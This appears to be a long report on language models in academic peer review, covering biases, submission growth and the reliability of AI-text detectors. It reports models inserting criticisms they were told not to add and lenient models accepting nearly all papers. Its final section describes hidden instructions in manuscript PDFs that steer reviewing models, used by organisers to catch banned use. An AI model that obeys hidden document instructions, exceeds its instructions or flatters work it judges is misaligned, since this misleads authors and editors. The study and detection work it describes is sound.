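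Human reviewers can respond to prestige far more strongly. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers at a finance journal the same paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Rejection was recommended by 23% of reviewers when only the laureate's name appeared, 48% when no name appeared, and 65% when only the little-known researcher's name appeared. This is an extreme contrast, and effects are often smaller. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 899 public-health professors each rated four abstracts, and changing the authors' country from a poor to a rich one clearly raised the rating of only one abstract.

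Hiding the authors' names is the obvious remedy, and Howell and colleagues argue that it should work better with models than with human reviewers, because a venue can control what text a model receives. But in their own study, before they altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini could identify who wrote six of the ten papers, apparently because its training data included earlier versions or press coverage. A model with web search could also look the paper up.

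Author identities leak to human reviewers in much the same way. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, studied 10,416 borderline papers at ICLR, where reviewing is double-blind. At equal reviewer scores, area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. The gap was 3.4 points when a preprint had revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none had. If the disadvantaged papers had faced a higher bar, they should have gone on to do better than the others, but the researchers found no sign of this. The area chairs may therefore have been using prestige as a rough guide to quality, which double-blind reviewing is supposed to prevent even when that guide is accurate.

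### What longer appendices invite

Authors often add an appendix to show thoroughness. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh and colleagues found that this can now count against them. They asked recent models to review papers from four machine-learning and language-processing conferences, all with at least 15 pages of appendix, and then had the same model trace each weakness to a section of the paper. GPT-5 drew on the appendix for less than 30% of its criticisms, compared with around 60% to 70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 8.4% for human reviewers at ICLR from 2021 to 2024. The result was similar through the programming interface, a coding agent and the chat page.

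On the ICLR 2027 papers, 62% of the models' criticisms drew on the appendix, but only 14% drew on it alone. The other 48% combined it with the main text, for example by pointing out that an equation and an appendix gave different values for the same setting. Such checks are useful, and few human reviewers have the patience for them. But the models' reviews also repeatedly included requests for more runs, significance tests and comparisons. Human reviewers who mentioned the appendix often objected that it contained essential material, a complaint that almost never appeared in the models' reviews.

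Whether this is a bias depends on what the review is for. An author preparing a final version should want to know about a wrong number on page 30. An area chair who sees eight such points may conclude that the paper is weak, even if none of them affects the main claim. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether the criticisms were correct or whether they lowered scores. If they do lower scores, authors will have a reason to leave out details and extra experiments, which would make papers harder to reproduce. *Ignore the Writing* (2026) proposes a review process that would make the habit useful. Humans would judge only a 1,500-word brief, and models would check an appendix of unlimited length by recomputing its statistics and rerunning its code.

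### Are models easier to please than people?

The evidence doesn't show that models are generally more biased than people. The measured effects of prestige on models are much smaller than the gap at the finance journal, but no study here gave the same papers to both people and models, and Howell and colleagues say they can't tell whether a model adds to human bias or reduces it. Polished writing seems to influence both. Among the finance papers that Lu and colleagues studied, a model's rating of the exposition helped predict which ones leading journals later published, either because good writing goes with good research or because human referees reward it too.

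Models seem to have more uniform tastes than human reviewers. All six models in the wording study favoured confident prose, and all nine in the affiliation study favoured famous universities, although the strength of the preference varied a great deal. Baumann and colleagues argue that this makes models easier to exploit, since an author who learns one human reviewer's tastes gains nothing with the next, while a single rewriting strategy raised scores from several models. This seems right, but human reviewers also share some tastes, and supervisors have long taught students how to write for them. An author without such a supervisor can now spend a few cents to measure how each change affects a model's score.

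Better models won't necessarily fix this. Confident wording swayed GPT-5.5 far less than it swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which might suggest that the problem can be reduced. But attention to appendices grew sharply between GPT-5 and its successors, and the newer of the two rewriting models was better at raising scores, so progress helps authors who want to game a review as well as venues that want to resist it. The affiliation studies used small or older models, and their results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

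A model's accuracy on ordinary papers is also a poor guide to how easily authors can sway it. Of the six models in the wording study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers' scores best, and better than the humans agreed with one another, but it also had the most lopsided preference for the confident versions. A venue choosing a model by its agreement with past reviews would have picked it. To find the weakness, the venue would have to score rewritten copies of its own papers, and repeat this whenever it changed the model.

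## What could happen to journals and conferences as institutions?

Models also let authors write more papers. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. Kim and colleagues report that submissions to the human-computer interaction conference CHI grew from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same three years. AAAI grew from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year. In an unofficial social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts ICLR 2027 at 60,000. According to another post, which Hiemstra includes as a screenshot, the conference received more submissions for 2027 than for all previous years combined.

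Journal submissions are also growing, though less sharply. According to publishers' figures cited in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), submissions in 2025 rose about 20% at Elsevier, to more than 4.2 million, and over 30% at Springer Nature, to 3.1 million. For comparison, scientific publication grew by roughly 4% to 6% a year for much of the twentieth century.

All these submissions need reviewers. In ICML's main track, 17,310 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, an average of just over five each. AAAI nearly tripled its committee, to more than 28,000 people, and Biswas and colleagues say that growth on this scale means recruiting people who may have less experience. For its 2027 conference, AAAI expects every author to join the reviewer pool. For journals, Achim cites data from a major submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share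 that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If invitations had exactly doubled, reviewers would have accepted about as many as before (2 × 22/43 ≈ 1.02).

### How growth could feed on itself

Some fear a feedback loop in peer review. Models make papers easier to write, so authors submit more of them. Reviewers then have less time for each paper, and some hand the work to a model. Reviews become less accurate, and decisions depend more on luck. This gives weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so more of their authors submit, and the reviewing load grows again.

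Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, worked out the last step mathematically. In their model, each author has a rough private idea of how good their paper is. Submitting to a selective journal costs the author c, and acceptance is worth v, so an author submits only if

chance of acceptance > c / v

If acceptance is worth five times the effort of writing and submitting a paper, authors submit when they think their chance of acceptance is above 20%. Noisier reviewing helps weak papers, so an author whose chance rises from 15% to 22% might now submit. If easier writing halves the effort, the threshold drops to 10%. Having many journals makes things worse, because authors can resubmit elsewhere and learn little from a noisy rejection about whether they should.

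Bergstrom and Gross blame causes older than language models, such as the growing career value of top publications. Their feedback loop amplifies a shock but doesn't run out of control. The system settles at a higher load than it would have reached without the feedback.

In Achim's model, reviewers volunteer time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, and editors use visible features of a paper, such as its ambition, to decide how closely to review it. When weaker researchers can easily imitate ambitious work, weak papers get more scrutiny and reviewers offer less time, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This would not happen if editors could observe quality directly, even if research became easier to produce. The effect on journals and conferences therefore depends heavily on whether editors can still tell good submissions from bad ones.

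### One journal's records

The best test of the loop at a journal comes from the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran 6,957 initial submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 onwards through Pangram, a detector that scores how much of a text appears to come from a model. For submissions, they mostly used the abstract. They used the first two years, before ChatGPT, as a baseline.

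Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. The whole increase came from papers whose abstracts showed clearer signs of language model use, while abstracts with little or no sign of it became rarer. This doesn't prove that models caused the growth, since many authors may have used them on papers they would have written anyway.

Gartenberg and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas (UTD) began ranking schools by their articles in 24 journals, including the one studied here. Some schools then published much more in those journals, presumably because they rewarded it. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar earlier records but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT appeared, monthly submissions from the more responsive schools rose by about 0.1 more per school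 than those from their counterparts, or roughly one extra paper a year. All of the difference came from abstracts with signs of language model use. When schools in mainland China and Hong Kong were excluded, the gap shrank to 0.07 and was only marginally significant. The measure of incentives is also crude. Still, easier writing combined with pressure to publish explains the pattern better than general growth in the field would.

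The extra papers were mostly weak, as the outcomes after ChatGPT's release suggest.

| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected by editors without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Heavy use of a model seems to be more common in weaker papers or among weaker authors, so the model-written text itself may not have made these papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the detector score no longer predicted the decision.

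Editors kept many of these submissions from reaching reviewers. Abstracts scoring above 30% made up 25% of submissions but only 18% of the papers sent out for review. To handle the load, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, and some deputies now handle over 250 manuscripts a year. The load on each reviewer stayed about level. So the extra submissions strained this journal's editors, but the next step in the loop, overworked reviewers, hasn't happened there. A journal that can't find 30 more senior editors might fare worse. Bergstrom and Gross also expect journals to reject too few papers before review, because each journal gets the full benefit of a review while all journals share the harm of tiring out reviewers.

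Reviewers have started delegating work to language models. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some sign of their use. The load per reviewer barely changed, so convenience may explain this just as well as fatigue. The evidence for fatigue is mainly self-reports, such as those of the ICML reviewers who blamed their workload for breaking the rules.

Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and allowed for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with more model-written text used more words about theory and fewer about data, and a standard formula rated them much harder to read. They also covered a narrower range of topics overall. These measures are based on counts of words and syllables, so they can't show whether the criticisms were wrong or whether delegating reviews to models weakens the selection of papers.

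The detector scores of a paper's reviews also had no clear effect on whether editors rejected it. The estimate is imprecise, though, and going from fully human to fully model-written reviews could have done anything from lowering the chance of rejection by 9 percentage points to raising it by 15. Selection could also get worse at the same rejection rate if editors rejected the wrong papers. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring the poor reviews and relying on their own judgement, which would protect decisions as long as editors have the time.

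Nobody has shown that weaker selection in turn draws in more papers. AAAI now punishes authors who use a model to rewrite one paper into near-duplicates to obtain "multiple lottery tickets". The rule suggests that organisers expect some authors to treat acceptance as a gamble, but it isn't evidence of how many do. At *Organization Science*, submissions rose while papers with heavy model use were doing badly, so easier writing and career pressure are enough to explain the growth without any such feedback loop.

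### Who answers for a judgement

Official AI reviews could also make peer review less accountable. An area chair can ask a human reviewer to defend a criticism, and can stop inviting people whose reviews are careless, but an official AI review has no human reviewer to question. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) addresses responsibility for wrong or harmful AI reviews by saying that humans make all decisions and that senior committee members must exclude harmful content. This covers offensive text, though it is less clear who is responsible when an area chair believes a plausible but false criticism.

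A reviewer who signs a model-assisted review may not stand behind every word of it. Of the ICML reviewers who had used a model, 82.6% told Kim and colleagues that they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews, and about one in six did not say this. But more of these reviewers felt that using a model had increased their sense of ownership (20.3%) than reduced it (11.1%).

In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) argue that accountability is the main thing a journal offers. They say a journal differs from an automated checking service because identifiable people make its judgements, using criteria that a scholarly community controls. This argument doesn't assume that humans judge significance better than models do. Even anonymous reviewers have some reason to be careful, because the editor knows their names, though one could object that they have never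 had to answer for much.

### When acceptance stops meaning much

The radiologist Michael Bruno notes that grant reviewers look for earlier papers in high-impact journals and that universities count publications when they hire and promote. Using publication as a shortcut for judging researchers works only while acceptance is a reliable sign of good work.

Bichler and Gopal model how the shortcut could fail. An endorsement is worth γV to an author, where V is the career value of a fully credible endorsement and γ is the share of endorsed papers that are genuine contributions. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 serious papers and 1,000 worthless ones, and endorses 20% of the serious papers and 2% of the worthless ones. Then γ is 200/220, or 0.91. If easier writing raises the number of worthless papers to 10,000, the journal endorses 200 of them and γ falls to 0.5. Some serious authors may then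 decide that the journal isn't worth the wait. If half of them leave, γ falls to 0.33, and the others have less reason to stay.

These numbers are illustrative and assume that the journal doesn't tighten its checks. In the full model, participation can persist as worthless papers accumulate and then vanish at a threshold. A journal that monitors the average quality of its published papers could miss the danger, because that average can rise while the total amount of good work falls.

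The 2% would probably not stay at 2%. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study with code and data. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies were rated above recent human preprints on experimental rigour but below them on novelty and significance. At a journal the agents had founded, referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. So far *Organization Science* shows little sign of this dilution. Nearly all of its published abstracts score under 15% on the detector, though the detector measures how authors write, not the quality of their work.

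If acceptance lost its value, committees would have to read candidates' papers themselves or find another shortcut. The easiest shortcut is the name of the candidate's university, and relying on it would hurt the people anonymous reviewing is meant to protect.

### Who learns to review

Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing. They learn to criticise papers partly by reviewing them, and in ten years some of them will be area chairs. Someone who has always started from a model's list of weaknesses may never learn to find the ones the model missed. Lamar Pierce, who edits *Organization Science* and worked on the study of its records, raises the related worry in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* that people may not gain expertise the way his generation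 did.

Reviewers who rely on language models may build less skill, but this risk has not been measured. Kim and colleagues cite research in other fields in which AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to build skill, and other research in which it supported learning. Of the ICML reviewers who used a model, 38.2% said it made them more engaged and 9.1% said less, though people are poor judges of what they have failed to learn. AAAI's rule that authors must review should give more young researchers practice, if they do the work themselves.

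### Suppliers and training data

AAAI's pilot used OpenAI's models and donated credits. Without the credits, the reviews would have cost less than $23,000, which Biswas and colleagues call a small fraction of the conference's budget, so the conference depends on its supplier less for money than for the model. The supplier decides when a model changes or disappears, and how harsh its reviews are. Verma led a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. The comparison is only fair if the 137 were a typical mix, and these are old models. But Verma's explanation, that companies train models to be caring and tolerant, would apply to any supplier that trains for a pleasant assistant.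 Nothing suggests that OpenAI tried to influence AAAI's decisions, but a conference that reviews papers about its supplier's products, or by its employees, would still benefit from an alternative, such as running an open-weight model itself.

Reviews can also become training data. ICLR publishes its reviews, which makes them an obvious source for anyone building a reviewing model, but a detector classed about a fifth of its 2026 reviews as fully generated. A model trained on them would partly learn from other models, and might pick up their shared preferences as if they were the field's standards. Hiemstra warns of "model collapse", the degradation that can follow when models train on model output. No study cited here measures this for peer review. A developer could avoid some of it by training on reviews from before ChatGPT, but the model would then learn the standards of 2022.

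### The system was already in trouble

Peer review already had problems before language models. Achim cites six ecology and evolution journals where the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Bruno calls peer review "broken" and says that editors now often choose reviewers more for their willingness than their expertise. He finds the resulting reviews increasingly random, and some seem to come from people who didn't read the paper. The NeurIPS consistency experiments also found that decisions depended a lot on chance.

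Keeping models out also has drawbacks. If each review took only four hours, reviewing for the main track of a single conference, ICML, took about 363,000 hours of researchers' time, or some 180 working years. Slow review delays good results, and a careless rejection by a human can lose a student a job just as a model's mistake can. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, therefore proposes building AI into the journal's own workflow and uses a formal model to analyze when that would reduce the workload.

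Growth in submissions is not always harmful. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which more submissions improve a journal, because it has more to choose from, until they reach a saturation point and quality falls. When AAAI received more than 30,000 abstracts for its 2026 conference, the organisers worried that one small problem could cascade into something unmanageable. They avoided this by finding thousands of extra volunteers, which will be harder each time submissions double.

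## Can a text detector prove that a reviewer used a model?

When a conference recruits thousands of extra reviewers in a year, its organisers know little about most of them. Their rules on language models only work if they can detect violations, and usually their only evidence is the review itself. Text detectors estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it, and the best ones now almost never mistake purely human writing for a model's. But many reviews mix human and model writing, and several venues allow some mixtures and forbid others.

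### How detectors work

The oldest method measures how predictable the words are. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and model-written text tends to consist of likely words. The detector averages over the n words of the review:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A detector gives a review a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words are likelier than the alternatives at the same points, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two models. Anyone can run these tools without training them, but they work best when the scoring model resembles the one that wrote the text, and a conference can't know which model that was. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open detectors on reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, and Binoculars was the best overall.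 With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 1% of human reviews, it caught 45% of the reviews written by GPT-4o. With a much stricter threshold that wrongly flagged about 0.2%, it caught only 17%.

Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Pangram's developers collect human documents, have models write close counterparts, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. Epoch AI gave both detectors 495 human passages from before ChatGPT, and neither flagged any as machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text. Detectors miss more machine text when a model imitates a particular author's style, especially in scientific writing.

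Conference organisers have the paper as well as the review, so they can have a model review the same paper and compare the two. Yu and colleagues did this, measuring how similar the reviews were in meaning and counting a submitted review as generated if it came too close to the model's. At the strictest threshold, this caught 63.5% of the GPT-4o reviews. But a human who raises the obvious objections will also resemble the model. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) compared each review with 45 model-written ones, and the method flagged 2% to 4% of purely human reviews, depending on how they measured similarity.

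By late 2026, one could also ask a strong general model whether a text was generated. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single prompt and one document at a time. Across 24 datasets, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of 9,687 human documents. It also gives reasons and quotations, which an accused reviewer could dispute more easily than a bare score.

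The same approach can reveal the identities of reviewers who did nothing wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous ICML 2020 reviews that had never been public. An author who asks a model whether a review was machine-written could also ask it for the reviewer's name. Reviewers can partly hide their identities by having a model rewrite their reviews, but a complete ban on models would remove that protection.

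### Estimating a share is easier than judging one review

The first large study of models in peer review avoided judging individual reviews. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated the sentences in a conference's reviews as a mixture from two sources:

probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × P + α × Q

P is the sentence's probability in human-written reviews, Q its probability in model-written ones, and α the share of model text. They estimated P from ICLR reviews that predate ChatGPT and Q from reviews they had a model write, using only the adjectives that appeared. "Meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of an ICLR 2024 review as in earlier ones. They chose the α that made the whole collection most probable.

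Detecting model use across many reviews is easier than detecting it in one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of model-written ones, and a model wrote 10% of all sentences. The word then appears in 1.9% of all sentences (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). In 100,000 sentences, it would appear about 1,900 times, compared with 1,000 if people had written them all. Chance can't explain a gap that large. But people wrote 900 of those 1,900 sentences, so anyone who accused the writer of each one would be wrong nearly half the time.

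Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model-written text. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR reviews, compared with 6.2 for the best detector that judged texts one by one. In real reviews, the estimated share of substantially model-modified sentences was 6.5% at the robotics conference CoRL in 2023, 9.1% at NeurIPS 2023, 10.6% at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2023. The estimate for ICLR 2023 was 1.6%, when the true figure was presumably close to zero. The researchers found no significant rise at 15 *Nature*-family journals.

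Journal reviewers' use of models did grow later. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran 29,544 reviewer comments from ten cancer-research journals through a detector. It flagged 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT and 4.8% of those from 2024. After the journals banned generative AI in reviewing in late 2023, detections dropped from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then started rising again.

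Even a good estimate of the share of model-written text doesn't show whose opinions the reviews contain. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate barely changed. But when a model expanded a reviewer's outline into full text, the method counted it as model-written. Evanko and Di Natale say that their tool couldn't distinguish generated text from translated or edited text.

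### Polished reviews

Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors can make the distinction that polishing rules depend on. They started from 3,499 reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had seven models produce versions with varying amounts of human input, for a total of 50,156 reviews. The table shows how often two commercial detectors labelled a review "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

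| Origin of the review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it without help | 0% | 1.0% |
| Human wrote it, model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Model expanded a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Model wrote it from the paper and the conference guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| The same, with general reviewing advice added | 99.3% | 95.8% |

Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews overall. It also wrongly flagged 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished, which is a problem because those reviewers would have followed the rules. This rate was 0.5% when GPT-5 did the polishing, but 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for a Qwen model. Some machine-translated reviews were false alarms too. When the researchers accepted every Grammarly suggestion in 100 human reviews, Pangram labeled none of them "AI".

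These figures are for careful polishing. The researchers gave the model only the review, told it to preserve the content, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Without these precautions, models often added criticisms of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the results "AI". A reviewer who attaches the paper and asks for better English may therefore submit objections they never had. It's debatable whether that reviewer has broken a rule that allows only polishing, but they probably meant to obey it.

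Pangram also has a "Mixed" label, which Saha and colleagues did not count as a violation. Counting it would have flagged about a quarter of the polished reviews. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that, for essays from before ChatGPT, false positives were rare when only the "AI" label counted but much more common when "Mixed" counted too. According to The Decoder, Pangram calls the boundaries between its categories "more of an art than a science".

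If a venue bans language models completely, a polished review is also a violation, so flagging one is no longer a mistake. The venue can therefore trust a flag much more. It would still miss most minor violations such as polishing, because Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human".

Newer models may be better suited to enforcing rules that let reviewers use a model to polish their prose but not to supply ideas. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who had its ideas. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 wrongly credited a model with the ideas in 0.7% of the texts that combined human ideas with model prose, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%. The sample mixed reviews with fiction, news and essays, so the rates for reviews alone could be different.

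### Were 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews generated?

The most widely quoted figure on models in peer review comes from a detector company. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used the company's tool to sort the conference's reviews into five groups, from fully human to fully generated. The tool put 15,899 reviews in the last group and detected some use of a model in more than half of all reviews. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it classed none as fully generated.

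The control shows that the detector rarely flags purely human reviews. It doesn't cover reviews that people wrote and then polished with a chatbot, since hardly anyone was doing that in 2022. Saha and colleagues, who tested a commercial release of the same technology, conclude that the 21% probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship.

How much this lowers the 21% figure depends on how reviewers used models. Suppose reviewers wrote 30,000 of the roughly 75,800 reviews themselves and then had a model polish them. At an error rate of 3.1%, the detector would label about 930 of these as fully generated, which is just over one of the 21 percentage points. At the 20% rate for careless polishing, it would mislabel 6,000, or about eight points. It would also label nearly all reviews that a model expanded from the reviewer's own notes as fully generated, and nobody knows how many of those there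 were.

Reviews with more model text gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that reviewers were letting models judge the papers as well as word the reviews. If a model had only rephrased reviewers' opinions, Emi says, the average scores should have been equal. But, as with *The AI Review Lottery*, the gap may only reflect which reviewers choose to use a model. The 21% is probably a fair estimate of how many reviews consisted mainly of model-written text, but it is too high, by an unknown amount, as an estimate of how many reviewers let a model do the judging.

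### How many accusations would be false?

Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations if innocent reviews far outnumber guilty ones. This could happen at a conference that receives 75,000 reviews, 30,000 of them only polished with a model, if the organisers allow polishing but accuse everyone whose review Pangram labels "AI".

If models generated 15,000 of the reviews, the detector catches 14,745 of them (98.3%) and wrongly flags 930 polished ones (3.1% of 30,000), so about 6% of the 15,675 accusations are false. If models generated only 1,500 reviews, the detector catches about 1,475 and still wrongly flags 930, so about 39% of the accusations are false, even though the detector's error rates are the same. The table repeats the calculation with the lowest and highest error rates that Saha and colleagues found for individual polishing models.

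| Share of polished reviews wrongly flagged | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false, if 15,000 reviews are generated | If 1,500 are generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (GPT-5) | 150 | 1% | 9% |
| 3.1% (average) | 930 | 6% | 39% |
| 5.5% (Qwen) | 1,650 | 10% | 53% |

When a conference succeeds in discouraging generated reviews, its accusations are less reliable, because generated reviews become rarer while polished ones remain. Separating ideas from prose helps but doesn't solve this problem. If Fable 5.2 kept its 0.7% error rate on reviews and caught 89% of the generated ones, as it did in the sample, then with 1,500 generated reviews about one accusation in seven would still be false.

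The risk also grows with each review a person polishes. Someone who carefully polishes five reviews has about a 15% chance that the detector flags at least one, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.969⁵). Requiring two flagged reviews before taking action would cut the chance of action to about 1%. But the errors probably aren't independent, since the same person is likely to polish every review with the same model and prompt.

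People who work in a second language have the most reason to use a model to polish and translate their writing, so they would probably make up a large share of the falsely accused. Evanko and Di Natale found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI.

### When NeurIPS used a detector on papers

The largest recent test of detectors as grounds for punishment involved papers rather than reviews. For its Position Paper Track, NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write the text themselves and allowed models only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, which splits a document into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the share it flags. It flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers. As a control, the chairs tested 159 papers from a similar conference held before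 ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged less than half of the text in each.

The detector can flag a long passage when a model wrote only part of it, so the chairs repeated the test with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Most of the papers in the original 42.7% had therefore scored that high only because of the passage length, though some of them did contain model-written text. The chairs also tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, and with the shorter passages only seven of them scored at least 90%. If all the papers in the original 42.7% had been like those ten, about 30% of all papers would still have scored that high. The further drop to 12.7% suggests that many papers mixed human and model-written passages.

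The text around a passage can change a detector's verdict on it. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) found that Pangram moved sentences from one category to another when only the surrounding text had changed. Pangram also rated an article that openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT as 93% human.

The chairs rejected 178 papers without a normal right of appeal. They rejected 77 of them solely for scoring at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author who had submitted several papers alone or had another paper rejected. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. For another 123 papers, which scored from 80% to 90%, the chairs asked authors to prove that they had followed the rule.

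Saha and colleagues think their results don't necessarily contradict these decisions. Their 3.1% is roughly an error rate per passage, and a paper has many passages. If the errors were independent, a merely polished paper would almost never have half of its passages flagged. They add that one author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper, and their short reviews can't show how often this happens.

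The chairs tested the detector on only ten passages for each permitted use, such as proofreading, and saw no false alarms. But if the true false-alarm rate were 3.1%, a test of ten passages would still show none about 73% of the time. Some of the supporting evidence may also have come from the detector, since another rejected paper by the same author might have been rejected for its Pangram score.

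Still, a detector suits the track's rule, which was about who wrote the text, better than it suits a rule that lets reviewers use a model to reword their own criticisms. A detector roughly measures who wrote the text, but not where the criticisms came from.

### Who should have to prove it?

The NeurIPS chairs admit that authors who use AI responsibly are "often indistinguishable" from those who break the policy. They argue that authors who rely heavily on a model should keep records, because the research community shouldn't bear the burden of telling the two groups apart. For each of the 123 papers in doubt, authors had to provide an online version with its editing history and identify three points in it: a draft from before the model's edits, the text just after the model's largest edit, and the submitted paper. They also had to show that the model had added no new substance and that a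 human had checked its work.

The opposite approach is to believe the reviewer. In Times Higher Education's *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a guest editor at a journal describes concluding that both reviewers of a paper had probably used AI to write large parts of their reports. The chief editor decided to treat the reports as genuine as long as the reviewers had not ticked the box declaring AI use. The guest editor refused to reject the paper on that basis and stood down. This rule protects honest reviewers from false accusations, but it harms authors, because dishonest reviewers can hide their AI use by leaving the box empty.

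It can make sense to ask accused reviewers for evidence, because they have their notes, drafts and chats with the model, while the organisers see only the finished text. An honest reviewer who has kept those records can settle the matter in minutes. But many reviewers type straight into a web form and keep nothing, and it would be unfair to punish them for lacking records nobody told them to keep. A venue that wants to use version histories should say so before reviewing starts. ICLR's current policy does something similar by collecting the reviewer's unaided assessment along with the final review.

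Harsher penalties should require stronger evidence. If a flag only leads an area chair to read a review more sceptically or to question the reviewer, a 6% error rate seems tolerable. It is far too high to justify rejecting the reviewer's own papers, which also punishes co-authors who had no part in the review. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, ICLR took a similar approach for its 2026 conference, announcing that detection tools would only help to sort cases for area chairs and would not count as evidence by themselves.

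Some evidence is easier for both sides to check. A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a fault no matter who wrote it, and so is a chatbot's opening remark pasted into a review. Copied text is also easy to check. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory describes a tool from IOP Publishing that compared about 500,000 reviewer reports with one another and found 89 exact duplicates and more than 750 reports that shared at least 80% of their text with another report. An accused reviewer can compare the two reports directly, but can't check a commercial classifier's probability that way. However, this kind of evidence catches only careless reviewers, and a duplicate proves copying without showing that a model was involved.

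A version history has a similar limit, because a reviewer could read a model's criticisms and write them out in their own words, leaving an ordinary editing history and human prose. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise borrowed ideas in stories that people had written in their own words from a model's plot. The success rates of the six strongest models ranged from 30% to 98%. Nobody has run the same test on reviews, where two people can easily arrive at the same objection independently.

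## What do hidden markers in manuscripts prove?

A text detector works only from the finished review, but organisers also control the manuscript that reviewers download. They can add a hidden marker, an instruction that human readers don't see and that tells a model to include particular words in its review. Those words should reach a review only through a model. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a mathematical limit on false accusations, and ICML used the method in 2026 to enforce its ban on models.

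Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure on behalf of the conference in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random and hid an instruction in the PDF that told any model to use both. Software later searched each review for its paper's two phrases. A person then read every review that contained them to rule out innocent explanations, such as a reviewer commenting on the hidden instruction. The organisers did not use a text detector.

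### Why a chance match is so unlikely

Rao and colleagues advise against choosing a phrase as a marker just because reviewers rarely use it. A phrase that is rare on average may be one reviewer's habit, and the test would then wrongly flag that person's reviews again and again. Writing habits also change, partly because people now read so much model-written text.

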